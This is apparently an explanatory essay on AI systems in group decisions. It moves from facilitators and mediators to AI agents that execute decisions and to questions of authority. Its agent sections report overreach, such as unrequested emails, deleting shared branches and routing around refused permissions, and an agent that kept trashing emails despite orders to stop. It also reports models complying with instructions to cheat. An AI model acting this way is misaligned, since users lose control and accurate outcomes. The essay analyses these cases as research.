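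Unaided groups mentioned an average of 1.7 of the private facts about A, compared with 1.9 for groups with private facilitators and 2.3 for groups with a shared one. Only the groups with a shared facilitator mentioned significantly more than the unaided groups. By the end of the discussion, all three members had enough facts to prefer A in 15 of the unaided groups, 12 of those with private facilitators and 19 of those with a shared one. The private facilitators therefore raised the success rate without producing more well-informed groups. Córdova and colleagues suggest that they helped groups act correctly on limited knowledge, perhaps by repeating facts that went against a member's first preference.

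The facilitator wasn't given the ratings or the right answer, but its instructions listed the attributes that mattered and, in the shared version, included which member held which. Its summaries also counted the exceptional ratings mentioned for each candidate. These counts served as a running score because the right candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings, a rule that real committees seldom have.

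Participants preferred the shared facilitator on seven of eight survey questions, and some disliked the idea that the AI was telling each member something different. The two versions had the same success rate, so these preferences are a good reason to let a committee's AI post where everyone can read it.

### More facts, but no better decisions

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, ran a larger experiment and found no such improvement. They put 1,475 participants into 281 groups of five. Each group had ten minutes to choose a city for a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw a single message encouraging them to share what they knew, and others had a facilitator, either an untrained human or GPT-4o.

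With each advantage counted as +1 and each drawback as −1, Eldoron, the best city, scored 6 across all 30 facts and Myloria scored 2. But on each member's own facts, Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron only 1 or 2, so all five members started with a reason to prefer Myloria, the wrong city.

GPT-4o was good at getting people to talk. Groups with it mentioned 2.9 more facts than unaided groups, and every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of them, compared with 39% of unaided groups. It addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators. Some participants appreciated being addressed directly, while others felt singled out.

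The decisions didn't improve. Eldoron won in 31% of unaided groups, 21% of groups that saw the message, 30% with a human facilitator and 23% with GPT-4o, and these differences could easily be chance. If the groups had added up the facts they mentioned, Eldoron would have won in 60% of unaided groups and 63% of those with GPT-4o. So the additional facts hardly changed which city the evidence favoured, and in both conditions many groups chose against the evidence they had discussed. Their choices followed the facts about Myloria more closely than the facts about Eldoron, possibly because everyone had initially preferred Myloria.

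### Why the results differ

Chance is an unlikely explanation. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of the facilitator runs from a gain of 7 to a gain of 41 percentage points in the hiring experiment, and from a loss of 23 to a gain of 6 in the city experiment. The two studies differ in almost everything else:

| | Córdova and colleagues | Alsobay and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group | Three people, at least five minutes | Five people, ten minutes |
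| First preferences | Each member's facts favour a different candidate | All members' facts favour the same wrong city |
| How to compare options | Count the exceptional ratings | Weigh advantages and drawbacks |
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
| Timing of messages | When the model rates one as helpful | Every 90 seconds, and when someone addresses it |
| Content of messages | Summaries, nudges, devil's advocate | Summaries and nudges |
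| Payment | Bonus for a right decision | Flat fee |
| Success | All three members vote for the right candidate | Most members report the right city as the group's choice |

The most likely explanation is a combination of members' initial preferences and how success was measured. In the hiring task, members disagreed at first and one already favoured A, so the facilitator could succeed by helping them settle the disagreement. In the city task, all members reported the same choice in 254 of the 281 groups, which left little disagreement to settle. Those groups needed to doubt their shared choice, and more facts weren't enough to make them do so.

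The newer model, the better timing and the devil's advocate may also have contributed. Testing the same facilitator on both tasks would show how much, but nobody has done this yet. Until then, it seems reasonable to expect a facilitator to help more when a committee is divided between A, B and C than when every member has read the same strong reference for B.

### The dissenter

A committee that agrees too early needs someone to object. Groups sometimes appoint a human devil's advocate, but that person may not believe the objections and, unlike an AI, can lose standing by making them.

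Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tested an AI dissenter in groups where rank discouraged disagreement. Each of the 12 groups, made up of three "seniors" and one "junior", chose an employee to promote and a company to hire as a contractor. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one, and the seniors would later decide whether the junior received a bonus. In one of the two tasks, GPT-4o posted a counterargument to the majority's opinion about every eight messages.

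People were more satisfied when the AI was present. On a seven-point scale, their rating of the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 and their rating of the outcome from 5.31 to 5.89. Their sense that it was safe to disagree didn't change significantly. Workload rose slightly, which could be chance. But one junior doubted that the AI was worth the energy if the decision stayed the same, and one senior said he increasingly ignored it.

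The AI in this experiment raised its own objections, which may differ from the junior's. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, therefore designed a system that lets the junior send the AI a private message, which the AI rewords and posts as its own opinion. The AI also posts its own counterarguments, so the seniors can't tell that anyone in the group disagrees with them.

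The 2026 experiment by Lee and colleagues compared the two designs in 24 groups, half with each. Every group also did one task without AI. The juniors' average ratings, again out of seven, show that the relay backfired:

| Juniors' ratings | No AI | AI objects | AI objects and relays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
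| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The interviews suggest why. Some seniors gave the AI's messages little weight because they came from an AI, so a junior who used the relay watched the group dismiss her argument. She couldn't defend it as her own without losing her anonymity. The relay also took effort because juniors had to study the task, decide what to tell the AI and wait up to eight messages for it to post. They reported higher mental demand (by about 0.8 points) and time pressure (by about 1.1 points) than without AI. They also typed somewhat more, but this difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

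Only 12 juniors used each design. The favourable result for plain counterarguments doesn't independently confirm the 2025 result, because the two papers probably share data. The juniors' safety scores with the AI are identical to two decimal places in both, and some interview remarks are nearly the same.

Neither experiment's task had a right answer, so the results can't show whether dissent improved the decisions. Dissent doesn't seem to have given the juniors much more power, since about 80% of the decisions in the 2026 experiment matched what the seniors preferred. An AI that makes a junior more satisfied with a discussion she still loses may be good for morale, but her satisfaction doesn't mean that a hiring committee considered her view.

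### Do groups rely on AI less than individuals?

Other members can also check the AI, because one of them may spot a mistake that the rest miss. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 students who each worked alone with an AI and to groups of four who shared one. The AI was a simulation that gave prepared answers. Thirteen were correct, including the first nine, which were meant to build trust.

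Groups were less likely than individuals to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. They weren't significantly more likely to reject its right answers, so the difference looks more like better judgement than general distrust. Individuals with the AI got 69% of the puzzles right, about the same as the AI alone (68%). Groups that saw the AI's answer before their discussion got 79%, and groups that discussed the puzzle first got 75%.

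In Natali and colleagues' study, the groups that talked before getting the AI's advice cut their wrong answers from 38 to 32 through discussion, then to 19 after the advice and another minute of discussion. These counts cast doubt on the study's conclusion that discussion with peers still improves performance most. The study is also very small. It describes six groups, though its error counts imply seven, and neither kind of group did significantly better than the AI alone.

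Lee and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Chiang and colleagues that supports the opposite conclusion. Groups predicting whether defendants would reoffend relied on the AI more than individuals did. The type of task may explain the conflict. A student who solves a logic puzzle can show the others why the AI is wrong, but nobody can prove during a meeting that a particular defendant won't reoffend. Hiring is more like predicting reoffending, so a hiring committee shouldn't count on its size to protect it from bad advice.

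Measuring reliance is also harder in groups. The usual formulas require an answer given before the advice, but a group that sees the AI's answer first has no agreed answer from before it. Natali and colleagues instead used an average of the members' individual answers, weighted by confidence. Their measure therefore mixes the effect of the AI with the effect of the discussion.

### The mediator

When the members of a group want different things, sharing facts won't resolve the disagreement. A mediator looks for a position they can all accept.

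The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024). Members of a small group each write their opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's shared view, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these rankings to simulate an election and selects the winning statement. The members then criticise that statement, and the first model revises it.

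The study's 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and group members' views often moved closer together. The preference was modest, but a program can mediate for thousands of groups at once.

In *Computation and Deliberation* on BLOG@CACM, the philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra objects that this isn't deliberation, because the participants never talk to each other. In his view, people come to understand one another's values through the friction that the machine avoids. He points out that the study measured agreement and endorsement but not whether people gained respect for their opponents or understood them better. He also worries that people who see the AI as neutral will examine its statements less carefully.

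Whether agreement is a fair measure of success depends on what the group needs. It is fair if a committee only has to approve the wording of a job advertisement. If the committee has to choose between candidates A and B, a statement everyone accepts can hide their disagreement. Everyone might accept "we need a strong leader who can learn our software", with A's supporters thinking of her large team and B's of her references, but the committee would still not have chosen a candidate.

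The system also influences which compromise the group considers, because many statements could win broad support and the members see the one it selects. It collects criticism and revises its text but doesn't defend a position, so it isn't a deliberator in the sense of the previous section. Córdova and colleagues draw a similar contrast between their facilitator, which leaves the conclusion to the group, and systems that present an AI-written text for the group's approval.

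### The member

The power of an AI's vote in a group decision depends on how often the other votes are close. Suppose four people and an AI choose between A and B by majority, and each person is equally likely to vote for either, independently of the others. The people tie in 6 of the 16 possible combinations, so the AI decides the outcome 37.5% of the time. A fifth person would have the same power. If the people usually agree, the AI's vote rarely matters, although its arguments might still influence them.

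Making an AI a formal member of a group doesn't guarantee that it will influence the discussion. *Amplifying Minority Voices* cites research by Zheng and colleagues, who found that an AI with nominally equal standing often played only a marginal role because it handled social nuances poorly.

Few real groups have an AI member, and the title "member" can suggest more power than the AI has. At Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, what appears to be an AI board member attends directors' meetings as a young woman on a screen, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Inside Kazakhstan's push to become a regional AI centre* (2026). An AI that only answers the directors' questions is an adviser, and it remains unclear whether this one has a binding vote.

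Albania's case is better documented because it went to court. In 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a virtual assistant, as a minister responsible for public procurement. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged parts of the presidential decrees behind the appointment, arguing that the government had created a new ministerial structure and given it powers with no basis in the constitution or the law. The Constitutional Court considered the case in May 2026 and rejected the challenge by a majority on October 8, according to Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026).

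The decrees therefore remain in force, but the court's reasons leave Diella with little more than a title. The court held that using AI can't create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, responsibilities or accountability, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026). It also found that the challenged provisions had no independent constitutional effect to review, that the members of parliament lacked standing to bring such a dispute, and that the case didn't concern a specific office-holder whose appointment it could examine. The court published its final decision on November 9, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026) summarises the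 decision in its headline as creating no new ministry.

If AI can't take over public powers, the officials responsible for a contract that Diella assesses still legally decide who wins it. But the ruling doesn't stop them from approving whatever Diella suggests, in which case Diella could determine the outcome.

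## The executor: an AI that carries the decision out

An executor carries out a decision instead of only advising on it. Once the hiring committee has chosen B, an executor can email her the offer, order her a laptop and take down the job advertisement. Most executors today are *AI agents*, which are language models connected to tools such as an email account, a web browser or a program that runs code.

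An executor can still influence a decision that people have already made, because an instruction never settles every detail and whoever carries it out makes smaller decisions along the way.

### What an instruction leaves open

Suppose the committee tells an agent, "Send B the offer." This settles who gets the job but leaves open the salary, the deadline for B's answer and the wording of the letter. The agent has to choose these itself or ask. If it offers too little or gives B only one day to reply, she may decline, and the committee would lose the candidate it chose.

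The amount left open depends on the instruction:

| What the agent does | Instruction | What the agent decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executes a stated choice | "Email B the attached letter at nine on Monday." | Almost nothing |
| Fills gaps in a choice | "Send B the offer." | Salary, deadline, wording |
| Chooses the means to a goal | "Get B to start by June." | Whether to raise the salary, phone her or pay for her to leave her current job early |

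Human assistants fill gaps in their instructions too, but someone who has worked for the company for years knows what it usually pays and when to check with the chair. An agent may know neither, and the instruction rarely includes this information. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that people often state the result they want much more explicitly than the authority they are giving. In their example, a user asks an AI assistant to organise a busy week. The user may be happy for it to move a routine appointment but not to cancel an important meeting, and the request doesn't distinguish between the two. An assistant that asked about every change would avoid the problem, but it would save the user little work.

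Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the AI company's log of incidents with its own agents. One user said "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Another user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", separate lines of work on a program's code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Both guesses were plausible, but a wrong guess about what to delete can do far more harm than one about how to word an email.

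People leave most details of execution to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, using a model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and classify them by who made them. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. These shares weight every decision equally, so they don't show who made the most important ones.

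Users who seemed to know the task well delegated more. Each of their prompts set off about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. Experts may be able to do this safely because they give more precise directions, which was one of the signs the model used to rate expertise.

### Five levels of autonomy

The framework in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes how much control a person keeps while an agent works. It names each level after the user's part:

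| Level | User's part | What the user can still change | In the hiring example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | Everything, because the agent acts only when the user calls on it or accepts its suggestion | The chair writes the letter and asks the agent for a better opening |
| 2 | Collaborator | The plan, the division of work and the agent's output, and the user can take over at any time | The agent drafts the letter while the chair works out the salary, and the chair rewrites what she dislikes |
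| 3 | Consultant | The direction of the work, by giving feedback, pausing the agent or requesting changes | The agent asks what matters most in the offer, drafts it and revises it on request |
| 4 | Approver | Whether certain actions go ahead, which the user can specify in advance | The agent completes the offer and asks the chair for permission to send it |
| 5 | Observer | Nothing, except by switching the agent off | The agent sends the offer and records this in a log |

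At this level, the user is a "consultant" whom the agent consults but who may no longer be able to edit the work directly or take it over.

The step from level 3 to level 4 changes who decides the details that the user didn't specify. In the framework's example, a user wants a report on the economic impact of AI. A level 3 agent may ask what the report should be like, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. Similarly, a chair who is only an approver first sees the salary in a finished letter. She can reject it, but the agent has recommended a salary by putting it in the letter, so it is a recommender as well as an executor.

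A level 4 agent also has to judge which actions are important enough to need approval, which the instruction leaves open too. At level 5, the off-switch helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. Sending an offer takes a second, so the chair would probably learn of a mistake from B. According to the paper, the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but the case for such agents is stronger in closed test environments, or where a person's involvement would demonstrably make the result worse.

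The paper also proposes a way to measure an agent's autonomy level. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks without a user, then add more human involvement each round until it reaches a chosen success rate. This method seems to confuse autonomy with capability, which the framework is meant to avoid. An agent that never consults anyone would miss the top level if it failed half its tasks, even though its user has no more control than the user of a competent agent with the same design.

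### Overreach

An agent can do more than it was asked to do while staying within its technical permissions. Suppose the committee gives an agent access to its email account and tells it to send B the offer. The agent does so, then sends rejections to A and C. It had permission to send email, but nobody asked for the rejections. If B declines, the committee has already turned away its other two candidates.

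Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found real cases like this among software practitioners. They interviewed 18 people who use AI agents at work and then surveyed 115. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others. Another said that agents with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited a project's README, the file that introduces the project. In both cases the agents stayed within their permissions but did more than the person expected.

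Permissions can't easily prevent this because they usually cover which actions an agent may take and where, such as editing files in a folder, but not the purpose of the user's request. The same edit can be what the user wanted in one project and overreach in another. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that tools treat what an agent may do separately from what the user intended.

A refusal can be as ambiguous as a request. One interviewee turned down several of an agent's requests for permission, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on another way. He couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits he had tried to set. In the hiring example, the chair might refuse to let an agent phone B's current employer, and the agent might then email one of B's former colleagues. The email is a sensible alternative if the chair objected only to the phone call, but it goes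 against her refusal if she objected to checking up on B at all.

These accounts come from interviews, so they can't show how often agents overreach. Users may also miss some cases. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents do, but 63% reported doubts about whether agents were taking the actions they claimed.

Anthropic calls an agent "overeager" when it pursues the user's goal by steps the user wouldn't approve, such as searching a computer for other people's access credentials after a login fails. It distinguishes this overreach from three other causes of harm: honest mistakes about what an action will affect, hidden instructions planted in a file or web page, and a model with a goal of its own. Sending rejections to A and C would be overeager, while sending the offer to someone else with B's name would be a mistake.

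### The deleted inbox

The best-known case of an agent acting against an instruction happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can take instructions by chat message. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, reproduces her account and describes her screenshots.

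Yue asked the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to make room for more text. According to Yue, her instruction was lost in the process.

The agent then started moving old emails to the trash, including everything from before 15 February that wasn't on a list to keep. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, Yue asked what it was doing, told it not to do that and twice told it to stop, but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer, in her words "like I was defusing a bomb". Krebs on Security (2026) gives a similar account based on her posts, and OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts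 the loss at hundreds of emails.

If Yue is right that compaction had removed her safety rule from the text the model was working from, the OECD's description of the agent as having "ignored" the rule is misleading. But compaction doesn't explain why her later messages failed, because she sent them while the deletion was under way.

### Why a sentence in a prompt is not an enforced limit

An instruction such as "confirm before acting" is part of the text a model uses to produce its next action. It makes some actions less likely but none impossible. The model can misread it, other text can outweigh it, and compaction can remove it. Yue's successful test was evidence that the model would follow the instruction when it was present, but not that the instruction would survive a longer conversation.

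An enforced limit works outside the model. If the agent had been given read-only access to the mailbox, the mail system would have rejected every deletion attempt, whatever had happened to the instruction. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, draws the same lesson from the incident and adds that a person may intervene too late once an agent has started acting alone.

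In some products, the agent may ask for approval before acting only if the user tells it to. According to OpenClaw's documentation, an agent with a single trusted user can by default run commands on the computer without approval prompts. The documentation describes this as intentional and recommends isolating the agent from the rest of the computer if the user needs strong boundaries.

Enforced limits are cruder than instructions. A mail system can block all deletion, but it can't apply a rule like "delete only what I won't miss". It also can't distinguish an offer the committee wanted to send B from a rejection it didn't want to send A. The committee therefore needs enforced limits for actions it never wants, and instructions for everything that depends on its purpose.

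### Delegation and dishonesty

Leaving gaps in an instruction can be convenient for someone who stands to gain from dishonesty. A committee might tell an agent to get candidate B to accept a job for as little money as possible, and the agent might falsely tell her that another candidate is about to take it. No committee member asked for a lie, but some may have been happy not to rule it out.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when they can leave the details to a machine. In the first of their four main studies, 597 people saw ten die rolls on a screen. For each roll, they earned the number they reported in US cents, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they saw. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others delegated the reporting to a simple program in one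 of three ways. In the second study, 801 people had the same task, but those offered a program could choose whether to use it. About half did, and they behaved much like the participants who had no choice.

| How the person reported | What the person specified | Share honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | Each report | 95% |
| Program with rules | The number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
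| Program trained on examples | One of three sets of past reports: honest, partly dishonest or always 6 | About 50% |
| Program with a goal | A point on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

More people cheated when they could specify the cheating less exactly. Köbis and colleagues attribute this to cheating feeling less wrong when someone can turn a dial towards profit and never has to write "report a 6 when the roll is a 2". Even people who wrote out the rules for a program cheated more than those who reported the rolls themselves, which the researchers hadn't expected.

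The 15% figure overstates the dial's effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest, so someone who chose at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time. A person who moved the dial one notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat. The effect still looks real, because the main results also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported numbers.

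The third study replaced the programs with language models. In ordinary language, 390 people wrote instructions for a human agent and for a machine, and 975 others acted as the human agents. By the writers' own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people didn't ask for significantly more of it from machines. But the human and machine agents behaved differently. When told to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 did so 79% of the time.

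In the fourth study's tax task, people earned money and then declared their earnings, and 35% of the declared amount went to the Red Cross. Human agents who were told to cheat fully complied only about 25% to 40% of the time across the two tasks, even though refusing cost them money. The models complied about 95% of the time in the die task and about 60% in the tax task.

The researchers also tried adding one of three warnings to the models' instructions: a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting die rolls is dishonest, or a ban on misreporting them. They put each warning either in the system's standing instructions or at the end of the user's instructions. In the die task, GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating with any of the warnings, but the other three models mostly kept cheating unless the ban came at the end of the user's instructions.

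These models are well behind current ones, which may refuse more often. The stakes were also tiny, at most 60 cents in the die task. People might behave differently when a salary or a real tax bill is involved.

Delegation can also improve behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegating to artificial agents made people act more for the group's benefit in a collective-risk game, in which group members have to contribute enough of their own money to avert a shared loss. People have also used human delegates selfishly. The same paper describes an earlier experiment by Hamman and colleagues in which people tended to pick the delegates who would give the least money away.

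### How much autonomy people give agents

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* found that people making hypothetical choices were reluctant to let an AI adviser act for them, but people who already use agents give them considerable freedom. Much of the detailed evidence on how people use agents comes from Anthropic and concerns programmers, who were among the first to use them heavily.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it work without approving any individual action in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to watch for trouble instead of checking each step, although they could also be interrupting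 more because the agent did more that needed correcting.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents its customers had built. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as emailing a customer. A model made these estimates, and some of the actions probably took place in tests. Even at a rate of 0.8%, a task of 50 actions would have about a one in three chance of including at least one that is irreversible, if these were spread at random. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the risk is much higher for some tasks and almost zero for many.

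Anthropic published more recent figures in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which it wrote to justify a change to its product. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented but only 3% of its requests to take a particular action. This fits the earlier finding that people mostly decide what to do and leave the agent to decide how, though many of the requests were probably for routine, harmless commands.

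The change gave agents more autonomy. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. In this mode, a second program checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classes as dangerous, so people no longer approve each one. In late October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. Users can still interrupt and redirect the agent, which puts them somewhere between an approver and an observer. Many will never have chosen that role, so future figures on how much autonomy people grant will partly reflect Anthropic's default.

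## Who decides: formal authority, effective authority and authority confusion

When a software default turns a user from an approver into an observer, she still owns the project but controls less of what happens to it. Economists commonly describe this split using the distinction in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) between formal authority, the right to decide, and "real" authority, the paper's term for effective authority. Shareholders, for example, have limited control over their board, which top executives may dominate, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

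### Why an uninformed boss says yes

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss has the right to choose one of several projects, and a subordinate investigates them. The projects all look alike at first, and at least one is so damaging that doing nothing would be better than picking blindly. Either person can try to find out what the projects are worth, but this takes effort and may fail.

If the boss is informed, she picks her own favourite project, whatever the subordinate suggests. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his favourite. She can refuse, but then she gets nothing, and if she picks a different project herself, she may choose the damaging one. As long as their aims overlap enough that his favourite benefits her, she does best to approve it. He then has effective authority, even though she keeps the right to overrule him.

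The same reasoning applies if the hiring committee is the boss and an AI recommender is the subordinate. Let *E* be the chance that the committee has studied the applicants well enough to choose alone, and *e* the chance that the AI has found a good candidate. Let *α* be the share of the best hire's value that the committee gets, on average, from the AI's pick. Then:

Chance that the AI has effective authority = (1 − *E*) × *e*

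Value of being informed = (1 − *αe*) × value of the best hire

Suppose *E* is 30%, *e* is 90% and *α* is 80%. The AI then has effective authority over 63% of hires, and studying the applicants is worth 28% of the best hire's value to the committee. With a better AI (*e* of 99% and *α* of 95%), studying the applicants is worth only 6%. As the AI improves, the committee has less reason to study the applicants, so effective authority can move to the AI without anyone deciding to transfer it.

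Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that also give a subordinate more effective authority, including overload, urgency, and a need for several superiors to agree before they can intervene. A committee with two hundred applications, a Friday deadline and a rule that only a unanimous vote can overrule the AI would meet all three. An uninformed boss still has some power. If the subordinate can prove what he knows, the boss can refuse to approve anything until he rules out the damaging options.

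### When one of the parties is an AI

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to an organisation that can give the right to decide to either an employee or an AI. The AI finds the organisation's best option with probability *E* and needs no motivation. The employee has to work to learn about the options, and her preferences may differ from the organisation's. Whichever one doesn't decide gives advice.

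If the AI decides, the employee's work matters only when the AI finds nothing, so she is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel". She works harder when she decides. Under one simple formula for how burdensome effort is, her chance of learning about the options is 1 − *E* when the AI decides and 1 − *βE* when she does, where *E* is the AI's chance of learning about them and *β* is the share of her own benefit that she gets from the AI's choice.

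In an invented example, the AI finds the best option 80% of the time, *β* is 50%, and the employee's favourite gives the organisation 90% of the best option's value. If the AI decides, she learns about the options 20% of the time and the organisation gets about 84% of the maximum value. If she decides, she learns about them 60% of the time and the organisation gets about 86%. The organisation does slightly better by leaving the decision to her, although the AI finds a good option more often than she does.

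A better AI can make the organisation worse off. With the same numbers and the AI in charge, raising the AI's success rate from 10% to 40% lowers the organisation's payoff from 83% to 72% of the maximum. The AI contributes 30 points more, but the employee contributes about 41 points less, because she makes less effort and her findings are needed less often. Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may sometimes prefer a less reliable AI than it could have. This result depends on how strongly people respond to incentives, and the paper has no data on that. The model doesn't apply to a professional who would read the files carefully anyway.

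An AI can also gain effective authority by controlling what people know. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep formal sign-off. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) points out that a strategic AI's beliefs about what the human knows could affect its incentive to share information. Similarly, in Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose aims differ enough from his boss's does better by withholding information that would help her investigate, because a well-informed boss would overrule him.

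### What authority confusion is

Everyone in these models knows who has the right to decide. The boss who approves a proposal without checking it knows she could have refused. In real organisations, people may not know who has that right, or may disagree about it, which is a separate problem.

"Authority confusion" has no settled definition in the literature. Researchers describe parts of it under other names, such as "authority projection" or "accountability-authority asymmetry". Here it means a state in which those involved are mistaken or disagree about who is entitled to decide, or about which output counts as the decision. Several other problems look similar:

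| Situation | In the hiring committee | Authority confusion? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Over-reliance | The members know that the AI only advises, follow it anyway and hire the wrong person | No |
| Loss of effective authority | The chair knowingly signs whatever the AI proposes because she has no time to read the files | No |
| Responsibility gap | Everyone agrees that the AI made the choice, but nobody can fairly take the blame for it | No |
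| Open transfer of authority | The company announces that the AI will choose all trainees from now on | No |
| Authority confusion | The committee thinks that its vote is final, while the personnel office treats the AI's ranking as final | Yes |

Any of the first four can occur together with confusion or lead to it. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), for instance, proposes a policy that continuously adjusts how much authority an organisation delegates to an AI as evidence about the AI comes in. This is an open transfer, but if the boundary changes every week, some staff will probably be following an outdated version.

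### Advice treated as a decision

The simplest confusion is to mistake an AI's advice for a binding decision. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Its main subject was "disempowerment", in which people end up with false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. It also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely, including *authority projection*, in which a user treats the AI as an authority whose guidance is superior or definitive.

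| Level | How the user treats the AI | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | As a tool or a peer, and disagrees freely | |
| Mild | Occasionally as an authority in a particular field | "you're the expert on this" |
| Moderate | Regularly ranks its judgment above their own | "you know better than me" |
| Severe | As a sovereign or divine authority | "I submit to your wisdom completely" |

A small model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating. This check is weaker than it sounds because, on a four-level scale, a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

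Severe authority projection was rare, occurring in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations, or over 150 in the sample. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, was much more common, at about 1 in 300. In one group of the authority projection conversations, users gave the AI titles like "Master" or "guru", asked "may I" before basic decisions, and wanted it to command or punish them. Their requests covered daily routines, relationships, money and physical safety.

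Not all of this is confusion. Some of the titles may be role play, and a person who calls a chatbot "Master" as a game isn't mistaken about who makes her decisions. Sharma and colleagues also say that deference is not disempowerment in itself, since patients reasonably defer to doctors. The "moderate" example may be true, because the AI often does know better. A user is confused about authority when she believes she needs the AI's permission, or that its answer settles a matter that is hers to decide.

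Even so, the ratings do seem to be higher in conversations that go badly. The potential for disempowerment was usually higher when authority projection was more severe. Among conversations with at least moderate disempowerment potential, those with more authority projection were more likely to contain signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message the AI had written. Authority projection and emotional attachment were most strongly associated with these signs. However, the same model rated both authority projection and its apparent effects from the same transcript, so part of the link could come from the rating.

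People can see authority in an AI even when nobody has given it any. *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility* (2026) draws on Sim and Choo's studies of advance care planning, in which people record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Participants were wary of AI agents that seemed to refine or reinterpret their stated wishes. If an agent meant to represent a patient revises her wishes and her family takes the result as her decision, they may follow a choice she never made when she can no longer correct them.

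### People who answer for decisions they can't change

Employers can create confusion by how they fit an AI into the work. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who used AI or other automated decision systems in their jobs: six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management settings such as shift scheduling and recruitment. It identifies three roles for the AI, defined by who decides and who has to answer for the result.

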